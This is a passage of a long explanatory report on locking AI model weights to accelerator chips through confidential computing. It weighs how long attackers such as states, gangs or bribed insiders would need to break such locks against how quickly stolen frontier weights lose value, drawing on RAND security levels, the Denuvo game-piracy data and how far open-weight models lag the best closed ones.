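# Does locking AI model weights to chips buy enough time? Attack cost and time against model obsolescence

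## What does it mean to lock model weights to a chip, and who might try to break the lock?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. When someone types a question to a chatbot, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Large models do this on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres. The weights are stored as files, which a thief can copy. A hardware lock defends against this by encrypting the weights under keys that only particular accelerators can use, so a thief who copies the files gets an encrypted copy that will not run.

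Given enough time and money, someone will probably break any lock of this kind. But a stolen model loses its value to the thief as newer models overtake it, so the lock only has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing. How long it lasts depends on which part fails first and who is attacking it.

### Why a readable copy is enough

Developers spend heavily to produce weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research needed to produce the weights. To run the model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the order and layout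 of the calculations that use the weights. The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the theft of weights with the theft of research know-how. Stolen know-how is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weights file gives "immediate, deployable capability". Whoever holds the file can also train the model further, and can remove the developer's safety measures in the process.

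Encrypting model weights in storage is routine, but they are useful only when the model is running. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) notes that the master keys behind website certificates and cryptocurrency "cold wallets" can stay permanently off the internet, while a model that serves customers has to be on machines those customers can reach. The weights also have to be decrypted there, because every multiplication needs their actual values. Techniques for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says they are not yet practical at the size and speed that large models need. Readable weights must therefore exist somewhere, and a hardware lock confines them to the inside of a chip.

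### How the lock works

On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) and the cloud company's administrators can all read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from all of them. The hardware blocks the operating system from accessing that region's memory and switches off the debugging tools that let an engineer watch a program run.

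Chipmakers have offered such regions on general-purpose processors for two decades, but large models do their heavy calculation on the accelerator, and anyone who could read the accelerator's memory could take the weights from there. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, says NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own protected mode and shipped with the feature in July 2023.

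With such a chip in place, the lock works in roughly this order:

1. At the factory, the chipmaker puts a secret into each chip. This is the device key, from which the chip's ability to decrypt the weights derives. On its Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA fuses in a private signing key that software, firmware and the host computer never see, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
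2. The owner encrypts the weights with a file key, then encrypts the file key with a second key that stays inside a key management service. The encrypted copy can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
3. When a server starts up, the hardware computes short fingerprints of the software it is loading and signs them. This signed statement about what the chip is and what it is running is called attestation. The protected program includes a freshly made public key in the statement.
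4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, it encrypts the file key under the fresh public key, so that only that one running program can open it, and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. Only the model's answers should leave.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence but splits the checking between a key broker and a separate verification service. The handshake normally happens once, at start-up. After that, the protection reduces throughput only modestly, by 1.0% to 7.5% when NVIDIA ran a large open model on its Blackwell Ultra chips. NVIDIA was testing its own product with a single model, but the result suggests that speed is no longer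 a strong reason to leave the lock off.

Designs differ in two ways that matter a lot to an attacker. The first is where the weights are decrypted. In stricter designs, only the accelerator ever holds readable weights, and the server's main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot decrypt. In looser designs, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its own trusted execution environment, re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator, so a flaw in either chip can expose them.

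Designs also differ in where the file key is kept. If an outside service holds it, the device key only signs a statement that the service relies on when deciding to release the file key. A thief who extracted a device key could sign a false statement for a counterfeit chip, at least until the owner stopped accepting signatures made with that key. OpenAI described a stricter goal of encrypting weights for specific GPUs or groups of GPUs, so that no other hardware could decrypt them.

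The protected region has grown with each generation of hardware. Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between GPUs that share a model, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, VentureBeat reported. elsiejang1 reviewed the public documentation after an industry workshop in October 2025 and found that NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only ones with on-chip support for this kind of protection, and that Google's and Amazon's own AI chips lacked it. Developers often run the same model on several makes of chip, so a thief can choose the least protected one.

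### What an attacker goes for

The cipher is the one part of the lock that an attacker can safely ignore. Even the lowest of RAND's security levels requires encryption with a key of at least 128 bits. A hypothetical machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. The next level up requires 256 bits, which would take far longer still. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a mathematical breakthrough or a capable quantum computer among the long-term risks. They also warn that careless use can weaken a good cipher. For example, weights files are so large that encrypting many of them under one key may exceed the amount of data the method can safely handle. But a thief doesn't have to wait for any of this, because other parts of the lock are easier to attack.

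The file key is one of them, and at 256 bits it is about thirty billion times smaller than a one-terabyte weights file. This difference matters for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets slowly from signals such as a device's power use or radio emissions. At an assumed rate of one bit per second, a thief would collect the key in a little over four minutes and the weights in about 250,000 years. RAND found that many experts therefore think it infeasible to leak a whole model this way but regard the key as a realistic target. RAND's examples include researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to recover decryption keys from the electrical emanations of ordinary computers, from outside the room. Data-centre accelerators differ from ordinary computers, but the same principle applies to them.

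A thief may not need to extract the key if the service that holds it can be made to release it. The service releases the key to whoever its access policy allows, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may only need to change the policy. An attacker can also get the key through the owner's neglect. If the owner retires a protected program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can run the old program again and exploit the flaw.

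Other attackers will target the chip itself. They may look for a mistake in its firmware or in the circuits that isolate protected memory. They may also use fault injection, disturbing the chip with a voltage, electromagnetic or laser pulse so that it skips or corrupts a security check. Today's accelerators have known weaknesses to such attacks, especially physical ones. Attackers can also tamper with the chip before it reaches the data centre, either at the manufacturer or in transit.

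The lock could also be broken by insiders, including the people who write and build the program that handles the decrypted weights and the few employees who can edit the key service's policy. Attestation confirms only that a chip is running the approved program, so every check will still pass if that program contains a few lines an insider added to send the weights out.

On a five-point scale, experts consulted by RAND gave bribery a 4 for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, meaning a 60% to 80% chance that a single attempt makes progress, and a 5 (above 80%) for the best-resourced states. These are rough judgements about an average technology company with basic security, and a careful AI developer should do better. Still, the lock gives a thief a reason to approach employees, since a bribe may cost much less than a laboratory.

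### What counts as a break

An attacker has broken the lock once they have readable weights that run on hardware they control. Copying the encrypted file is not enough, although a thief may store it for years in the hope of decrypting it later ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training an imitation on the answers, produces a different model and does not break the lock. Someone who seizes a server and keeps it running has not broken it either, because they can use the model only on those machines, and only while the machines work and the key service keeps responding.

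A thief might also find a forgotten unencrypted backup, or a copy left over from training, which usually takes place outside the lock. Stealing such a copy harms the owner as much as breaking the lock would, but it doesn't affect how long the lock lasts. A developer who leaves these copies around has wasted the money spent on locking the rest.

An attacker who steals even a rough copy of the weights has broken the lock if the copy runs. RAND cautioned that models still perform decently with 4 bits of precision per weight, instead of the 16 that developers often use, and that for some designs as little as a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities.

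### Where the idea came from

According to elsiejang1, trusted execution environments predate the current generation of AI, and NVIDIA began researching a GPU version because a single customer asked for one. The idea of using them to guard frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable current models, gained prominence in May 2024, when OpenAI published six proposals for protecting advanced AI, with trusted computing for accelerators first. OpenAI noted that researchers had found a number of vulnerabilities in the versions for ordinary processors and wrote that "we cannot expect GPU equivalents to be flawless".

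RAND's report came out the same month and drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of attacker a system should withstand. Confidential computing, the industry's name for running programs inside attested trusted execution environments, first appears at SL4, with conditions. The protected region must resist physical attack, which the GPU versions of the time did not. It must run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the protected region and never leave it. The common arrangement with a cloud company's key service does not meet this last condition, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge.

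For SL5, RAND proposed an AI version of the hardware security module, the sealed device in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most sensitive keys. A hardware security module carries out a few fixed operations and never reveals the key. The AI version, now known as the secure weight module, would hold the weights and run the model inside the same sealed boundary. RAND knew of no working example and judged SL5 unattainable in 2024.

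The interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was worth pursuing, but they disagreed widely about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought SL3, which does not require confidential computing, was enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement among specialists, a single confident estimate of how long a lock would hold deserves little weight.

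### Who might try

RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe attackers. The scale is still in use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in 2026. All figures in the table come from RAND's definition, and the budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Duration | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
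| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institution, standard operation | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
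| OC5 | Leading cyber-capable institution, top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures in the table define how large an operation has to be to belong to each class. RAND chose them to cover theft by any route, from a phishing email to an armed break-in. They don't predict that a syndicate would need several months to break a hardware lock, or a great power several years. An OC5 team might open a particular chip in a week, and an OC3 team might spend its million dollars and fail. Estimating the time needed to break a lock requires looking at how long attacks on real chips have taken.

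The budgets can also mislead because a state that already employs chip specialists and owns the laboratories pays only the additional cost of one more target, which may be far below the cost of starting from nothing. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an owner may face repeated attempts even if any single one would probably fail. OC3 also groups an outside gang with a disgruntled senior researcher because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the gang has to defeat the lock, while the researcher may have the means to bypass it.

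The host state, where the data centre stands, does not fit the scale because it can take physical control of the building and everything in it. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A host state can send in its own engineers and give them as long as they need, without having to smuggle a chip out of a guarded hall or hide the work from the operator.

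## How can the time to break a lock be weighed against a model's loss of value?

Comparing the two requires a rule for how fast stolen weights lose value. The simplest rule is a constant half-life: in every period of length h, the weights lose half of whatever value they still had. If V0 is what the weights are worth to a particular thief on the day the owner installs them, their worth t months later is:

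V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

If a model's value halves every six months, about 71% of it is left after 3 months, 25% after 12 and 6% after 24. Six months is a convenient figure for arithmetic, but the real half-life depends on how fast better models appear and what the thief wants the weights for.

A thief who expects the break to take T months has a reason to try if:

p × V(T) > C

Here p is the chance of success and C is the cost of the attempt. The same condition can be turned round to give the longest break worth attempting:

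T < h × log2(p × V0 / C)

Suppose the weights are worth $100 million to a foreign intelligence service. The service has an even chance of success and would have to spend $10 million, RAND's upper bound for a standard state operation. The attempt is worth making if the service expects to finish within about 14 months. If the attempt costs only $5 million, that limit rises to about 20 months. Halving the cost adds one half-life, here six months, to the limit, so slowing the thief by six months protects the owner as much as doubling the thief's costs. The limit also rises with V0, by two years if the weights are worth 16 times as much to the thief.

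The rule assumes that the thief decides once, at the start. A real thief spends money gradually and can stop if the early work goes badly, so it may be worth starting on a chip that the rule would exclude. States may not value the weights in dollars, in which case V0 is the most they would give up to have them.

### Why an uncertain break time helps the thief

Nobody knows T in advance. If a break took exactly 24 months, the thief would get weights worth 6% of their original value. Suppose instead that the break takes 24 months on average, with the same chance of success in every month (an exponential distribution). The expected share of the value left when the lock opens is then:

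1 / (1 + m × ln 2 / h)

If the mean break time m is 24 months and the half-life is six months, this comes to about 27%, more than four times the earlier figure.

The thief does better because the model's value falls steeply at first and slowly later. Finishing at 12 months instead of 24 raises the value left from 6% to 25%, while finishing at 36 months lowers it only to just under 2%. Under the exponential assumption, the thief has a 22% chance of finishing within six months, and those quick successes account for about 61% of the expected value.

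The exponential case is fairly extreme because it allows a break on the first day, while a new attack on a chip usually needs some research before it can work. But milder uncertainty also helps the thief. If the break is equally likely to take 12 months or 36, the expected value left is 13%. If nothing can succeed in the first 12 months and the break then takes another 12 on average, it is about 10%. All these examples average 24 months, so an owner can learn little about how good a lock is from the average alone, and a dependable minimum is more useful. With an exponential break time, the lock would need an average of about 130 months, or nearly eleven years, to bring the expected value down to 6%.

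Several attackers make this worse for the owner. If four teams work independently, each with an exponential break time averaging 24 months, the first success comes after six months on average, and the expected value left when it comes is 59%. The other three teams may gain nothing, but if the winner sells or publishes the weights, the owner's protection lasts only until the fastest team succeeds.

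### The clock starts when the chip goes on sale

The examples so far assume that the thief starts work on the day the owner installs the model. But much of the work of attacking a chip is research into its design, which a thief can do on any chip of the same generation, even one bought before the model existed. The first break of a chip generation, which includes all that research, must therefore be treated separately from a repeat break, which uses a known method.

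People who certify the chips in bank cards already make this distinction. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack's difficulty in two phases: "identification", which covers devising the attack and demonstrating that it works, and "exploitation", which covers carrying it out on another chip using a step-by-step script. The guidance assumes that a different attacker carries out the second phase with the full script. It acknowledges that this is a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share their scripts.

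Time spent repeating an attack earns more points than time spent researching it. A repeat that takes between a week and a month scores 6, the same as research that takes more than four months. If the research uncovers a master key shared by every chip, the repeat scores nothing, because the attack script can include the key. ENISA says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product and may have to estimate how long a longer attack would take. A certificate therefore gives limited direct evidence about a lock that needs to last for years.

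For a model owner, the distinction matters because new models keep arriving on old chips. Assume that the first break takes 30 months from the day the chip goes on sale and that a repeat takes one month. The protection a model gets then depends on when the owner installs it:

| Model installed | Time until the lock opens | Value left (six-month half-life) |
|---|---|---|
| At the chip's launch | 31 months | 3% |
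| Month 12 | 19 months | 11% |
| Month 24 | 7 months | 45% |
| Month 36 | 1 month | 89% |

The figures in the table follow from the assumptions. An owner who installed a new model every six months over a six-year service life would install twelve models. Seven of them would be installed at or after the first break, and the lock would protect each of those for one month.

The attacker's work can start a little after the launch if the attacker has trouble buying a chip, or before it if the attacker has a source at the manufacturer. The owner may be able to repair a flaw through a software update, which would force the attacker to redo some of the research. A flaw in the circuits is much harder to repair on chips already in use.

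### Chips outlast models

How much this matters depends on how long accelerators stay in use. Google's cloud service began offering a trial version of NVIDIA's P100 on September 21, 2017, according to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017), and scheduled its shutdown for September 15, 2026, almost nine years later. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, that both clouds retired the K80 after about seven, and that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. Few accelerators wear out. At one American supercomputing centre, operators physically replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year.

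Newer chips seem likely to last about as long. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the A100s now in use as "mission-capable from 2020 through 2029", according to Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips*. CoreWeave, a cloud company, told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that prices for earlier generations were at or above their levels from years ago. But both companies benefit if customers believe that chips last, and Zeoli reports that the A100's rental price fell from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 today. Even so, operating an A100 costs only about $0.40 an hour, so its owner has a good reason to keep it running.

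Investors disagree about how long chips remain worth owning. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI hardware over five or six years, but a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) thinks its real life is much shorter. The investor Michael Burry puts the economic life at two to three years, according to The National Law Review. The argument is mostly about reported profits. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running.

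The lock matters for as long as an owner keeps loading new frontier models onto a chip. This is probably shorter than the chip's full service life, because old chips can run smaller models that nobody would spend millions to steal. The P100 also had no lock, so its nine years show only how long cloud companies keep hardware. The H100 is a better example because it has had a protected mode since July 2023. That gives attackers about 41 months to study it by December 2026, well over the 30 months assumed above. The H100 is still in demand. Zeoli reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026.

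Models are replaced much faster than chips. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws each Claude model from customers. Counting from the date in each model's identifier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lasted 12 months and Sonnet 4 lasted 13. Anthropic set the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months after its date. New models arrived well before the old ones were retired. Sonnet 4 is dated 12 weeks after Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 followed about four and a half months later. At that pace, even if a chip lasted only Burry's two years, five or more new models would come out in a single product line during its life. The attacker would already have done much of the research needed to break the lock before all but the earliest of them were released.

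### One broken chip is enough

A developer may run a model on thousands of accelerators, each with its own device key, so breaking one chip does not open the others. But a thief needs to break only one, because every copy of the model holds the same weights.

ENISA compares two kinds of smartcard. In one, each card holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week to extract them is too slow to be useful. In the other, the cards hold keys shared by the whole system, and an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A hardware lock is closer to the second case, even if each device has its own key, because all the keys protect the same weights. The owner can't deactivate those weights after a theft, and once readable they keep working for whoever has them.

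Developers often split large models across several accelerators. A thief who reads the weights from chip memory then needs a complete set of those chips, but one who extracts the file key for the whole model may need only one chip.

Even a lock that defeats nine attempts out of ten is weak protection if the thief can keep trying. Suppose an attack works on only one chip in ten and destroys the rest. A thief with 22 suitable chips would have about a 90% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Getting 22 chips out of a guarded data centre would be hard for a gang but might be easy for the state that controls the building.

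### Copying now and decrypting later

A thief can steal the encrypted file years before a method for breaking the chip is ready, and needs to get into the owner's network only once. Anyone who later obtains the key to that copy can read it, even if the owner has since moved the model to better chips or encrypted it again under new keys, because those changes don't affect the stolen copy.

A stolen copy of the encrypted weights is useful only if the thief can get a key to it. If the accelerators can open the file on their own, the thief needs one of them, and a retired chip may leave the data centre with its device key intact. If an outside service holds the file key, the owner can delete it, which makes the copy worthless unless the thief already has the key. The weights also lose value while the thief waits. If their value halves every six months, a file stolen on the day of installation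 and opened three years later has less than 2% of its original value.

Cryptographers have worried about this kind of delay for years because of quantum computers, which could eventually break the methods that now protect most internet traffic. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should move to quantum-proof methods before such machines exist, and sooner still if their data needs to stay confidential for a long time. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives Mosca's rule as an inequality. An organisation is in trouble if:

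X + Y > Z

X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the organisation will take to change its encryption, and Z is the time until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, the change takes five years, and the quantum computer arrives in year 12. A record encrypted the old way at the end of year 5 must stay secret until year 15, but anyone who copied it can read it from year 12. Encryption Consulting's *Mapping Mosca's Theorem to Your Unique Q-Day Risk Timeline* explains that harvest-now-decrypt-later attacks mean X + Y already exceeds Z for many organisations with long-lived secrets.

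The same inequality works for locked weights. X becomes the time until the weights are no longer worth stealing, Y is how long the owner keeps installing new models on a given chip generation, and Z is the time until a thief can open the lock. If the lock opens after 31 months, as assumed earlier, and the owner wants each model to fall to 6% of its value first, which takes 24 months, the owner has to stop installing new models on the chip seven months after it goes on sale. An owner who accepts losing a model at 25% of its value can continue until month 19. Both limits are shorter than the most pessimistic estimates of how long chips are worth owning.

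Z is uncertain in both settings. Utimaco quotes Mosca's April 2015 estimate of a one-in-seven chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental public-key method by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Using probabilities instead of a single date makes sense for locked weights too, because an early break does the most damage. Owners of weights also may not learn that a chip has been broken, since the attacker may keep quiet about it, so they may go on installing models long after Z has passed.

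### A temporary lock that was enough

Copy protection on video games only has to last for a while, and its effect on revenue has been measured. Since 2014, publishers have used a program called Denuvo to stop people from running unpaid copies of PC games. Pirates often break it eventually, which is called cracking the game. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games sold on the online store Steam between 2014 and 2022. Games cracked in the first week lost about 20% of their total revenue, and those cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. When the crack came after twelve weeks, the average loss was "nearly zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

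Comparing games cracked early with games cracked late could mislead if pirates went after the most popular titles first. TechSpot reported that Volckmann looked for anything that predicted a quick crack and found no effect from popularity, price, genre or gameplay. Among games that interested pirates at all, the timing looked random, so Volckmann could attribute the difference in revenue to the crack. The main weakness is that Volckmann had no sales figures and estimated revenue from Steam reviews and player counts.

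These results fit the half-life formula quite well. A fall from 20% to 5% over about six weeks is two halvings, which implies a half-life of roughly three weeks. The formula then predicts a loss of just over 1% for a crack at twelve weeks, or four half-lives, which is close to what Volckmann found. For weights with an assumed half-life of six months, four half-lives would be two years.

Denuvo also shows how suddenly a temporary lock can stop being enough. In early 2026, pirates found a way around it that worked on many games. TechSpot reported that they were bypassing major new releases within hours and older games at a faster rate than before, and that tens of new bypasses appeared every day. According to HotHardware, every single-player game under Denuvo outside virtual reality can now be cracked or bypassed. Denuvo's owner said it was preparing a countermeasure, and one later release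 stayed protected for days instead of hours.

Conventional cracking, which takes separate work on each game, also sped up. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* describes one anonymous cracker releasing five games in one day, and a lawsuit by Denuvo over 26 titles. During the years Volckmann studied, each new game was a new problem for pirates, which usually gave the publisher some time. Once the general method was discovered, most of the work on a new game repeated earlier work, and the game had little protection even in its first week.

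Game locks are easier to attack than hardware locks in some respects. Denuvo is software that runs on the pirate's own computer, and anyone can buy a copy of the game on release day. A thief of model weights has to obtain the encrypted file and may also need access to a working chip that can decrypt it. But the typical game pirate is a hobbyist with a small budget, while a state may spend a billion dollars on a top-priority operation. Pirates also announce their successes, so a publisher learns at once that the lock has failed. An intelligence service would have strong reason to hide a break and use it again on the next model.

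Games and model weights also lose value for different reasons. A game earns most of its money soon after release because eager customers buy early, and publishers can predict that pattern from past releases. Weights lose value when better models become available to the thief. If AI progress slowed, the lock would have to last longer, so a developer could not know in advance that two years would be enough.

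Volckmann's figures are averages of lost revenue, which suits a publisher with many games, because losses on one title matter little if the lock holds on most of the others. A frontier developer has only a few models to lose, and much of the harm from a theft may fall on others. If a stolen model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it does not lose half of that ability every six months just because newer models sell better.

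## How quickly do stolen frontier weights lose their value?

The examples so far assumed that stolen weights lose half their value every six months. We can improve on that assumption using the release and withdrawal dates that developers publish, and several groups' measurements of how long free models take to catch up with paid ones. This evidence doesn't directly measure what stolen weights are worth, because their value also depends on the thief's purpose and on what the thief could get without stealing.

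### Three dates in a model's decline

A closed model is one whose developer sells access to it but keeps the weights private. Three events mark its decline: its developer releases a better model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) matches it, and its developer stops offering it to customers.

The table below shows how many months after release each of these events happened for seven models. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. A developer has surpassed its own model when it releases another with a higher ECI, and an open-weight model has matched it when it scores at least as high. The matching dates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 instead come from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), who ran their own set of benchmarks for the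 research firm SemiAnalysis.

The withdrawal dates apply to each developer's own programming interface. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic and, for Gemini, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices. Most of OpenAI's release dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their products.

| Model | Release | Months until its developer surpassed it | Months until an open-weight model matched it | Months until withdrawal |
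|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 4.0 (o1-preview) | 7.5 (DeepSeek V3) | 32.1 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 3.7 (GPT-5) | 9.4 (Kimi K2.5) | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 2.5 (Opus 4.1) | 2.1 (Qwen3-235B) | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | 5.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.4 (Kimi K2.5) | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 4.1 (GPT-5.2) | 8.4 (Kimi K2.6) | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 2.4 (Opus 4.6) | 4.4 (GLM-5.1) | 13.9 |
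| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 1.8 (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 6.0 (GLM-5.2) | Still in service |

Four of the withdrawals (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5) are scheduled for December 2026 or January 2027. The median time is 3.7 months to the developer's own replacement and 7.4 months to an open-weight match. Small score differences can change the open-weight figure a lot. GLM-5.1 passed Opus 4.5 by 0.05 points, well within the index's margin of error, and fell 0.06 points short of GPT-5.

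Claude Opus 4 is the exception, because a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba passed it before Anthropic had improved on it. Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic did not compete for the top benchmark scores in that period and was turning Claude into a coding agent. The index therefore probably understates how long Opus 4 led in the work people bought it for.

The date a model is withdrawn is a poor guide to when its weights lose their value. Developers withdraw models for practical reasons, and Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones. It has promised to preserve the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, so a withdrawn model can still be stolen. Google Cloud retired each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly one year after its release, which looks more like a fixed schedule than a judgement about either version.

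Google can also retire models much sooner. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on November 18, 2025 and shut it down on March 9, 2026, less than four months later. The model had an ECI of 153, while Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models at the time, had 148. A thief with the Gemini weights would still have had a better model than the free alternatives after Google's customers lost access.

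Some models keep loyal users long after better ones exist. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after withdrawing it, because some subscribers wanted more time and preferred it for things like creative work (OpenAI, 2026). It left ChatGPT for good in February 2026 but stays available to programmers until January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after only four months, but programmers will be able to use it for more than a year after that.

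### How far behind are the free models?

The best-known estimate is that open-weight models lag the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

Epoch treated the closed model as "not significantly better" if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index, each using a random resample of the benchmark scores. This is a generous test, since a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and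 a half months apart, which also suggests that four months is on the low side.

The answer also depends on which release the count starts from. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. That score falls between those of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind if the count starts from GPT-5, but five months behind if it starts from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that this is a general problem when models improve in jumps. Counting from the weaker model overstates the gap and counting from the stronger one understates it, so scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

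For a hardware lock, the longer count is usually the right one, because the owner wants to know how long a thief would benefit from weights stolen on release day. A thief who stole GPT-5 that day would have stayed ahead of the free models for about eight months. The table above uses this count, which is partly why its figures are higher than Epoch's average.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, or more exactly 3.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. That interval includes four months, and Epoch calculated the two averages differently, so the change from three to four is weak evidence that the gap has widened. The lag has also varied widely around the average. Meta's free Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model in mid-2024, whereas DeepSeek-V2 had taken about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

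Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, found a bigger gap. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Based on about 110 of these measurements, it estimated the current lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not published. The likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, deliberately or not. Epoch agrees that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Private tests may also overstate the lag, because people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. That could explain part of the difference, but probably not why the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests.

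These studies also disagree about the trend. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight developers catch up about twice as fast in each new era. By their dating, open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. But this trend rests on only three points and depends on which model is chosen to open each era. GPT-5.2 came out only weeks after Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests and stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months.

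Cloutier and colleagues' own experience is a good reason not to trust the scores too far. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Fable 5, and may score higher on their composite, which would mean the lag had almost disappeared by that measure. But they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the products built around it and largely because benchmarks don't fully capture performance on real tasks.

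### The lag in cyberattack skills

Many thieves care more about a particular skill than about general ability. Hacking is the best-studied example, and most estimates for it are somewhat above four months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

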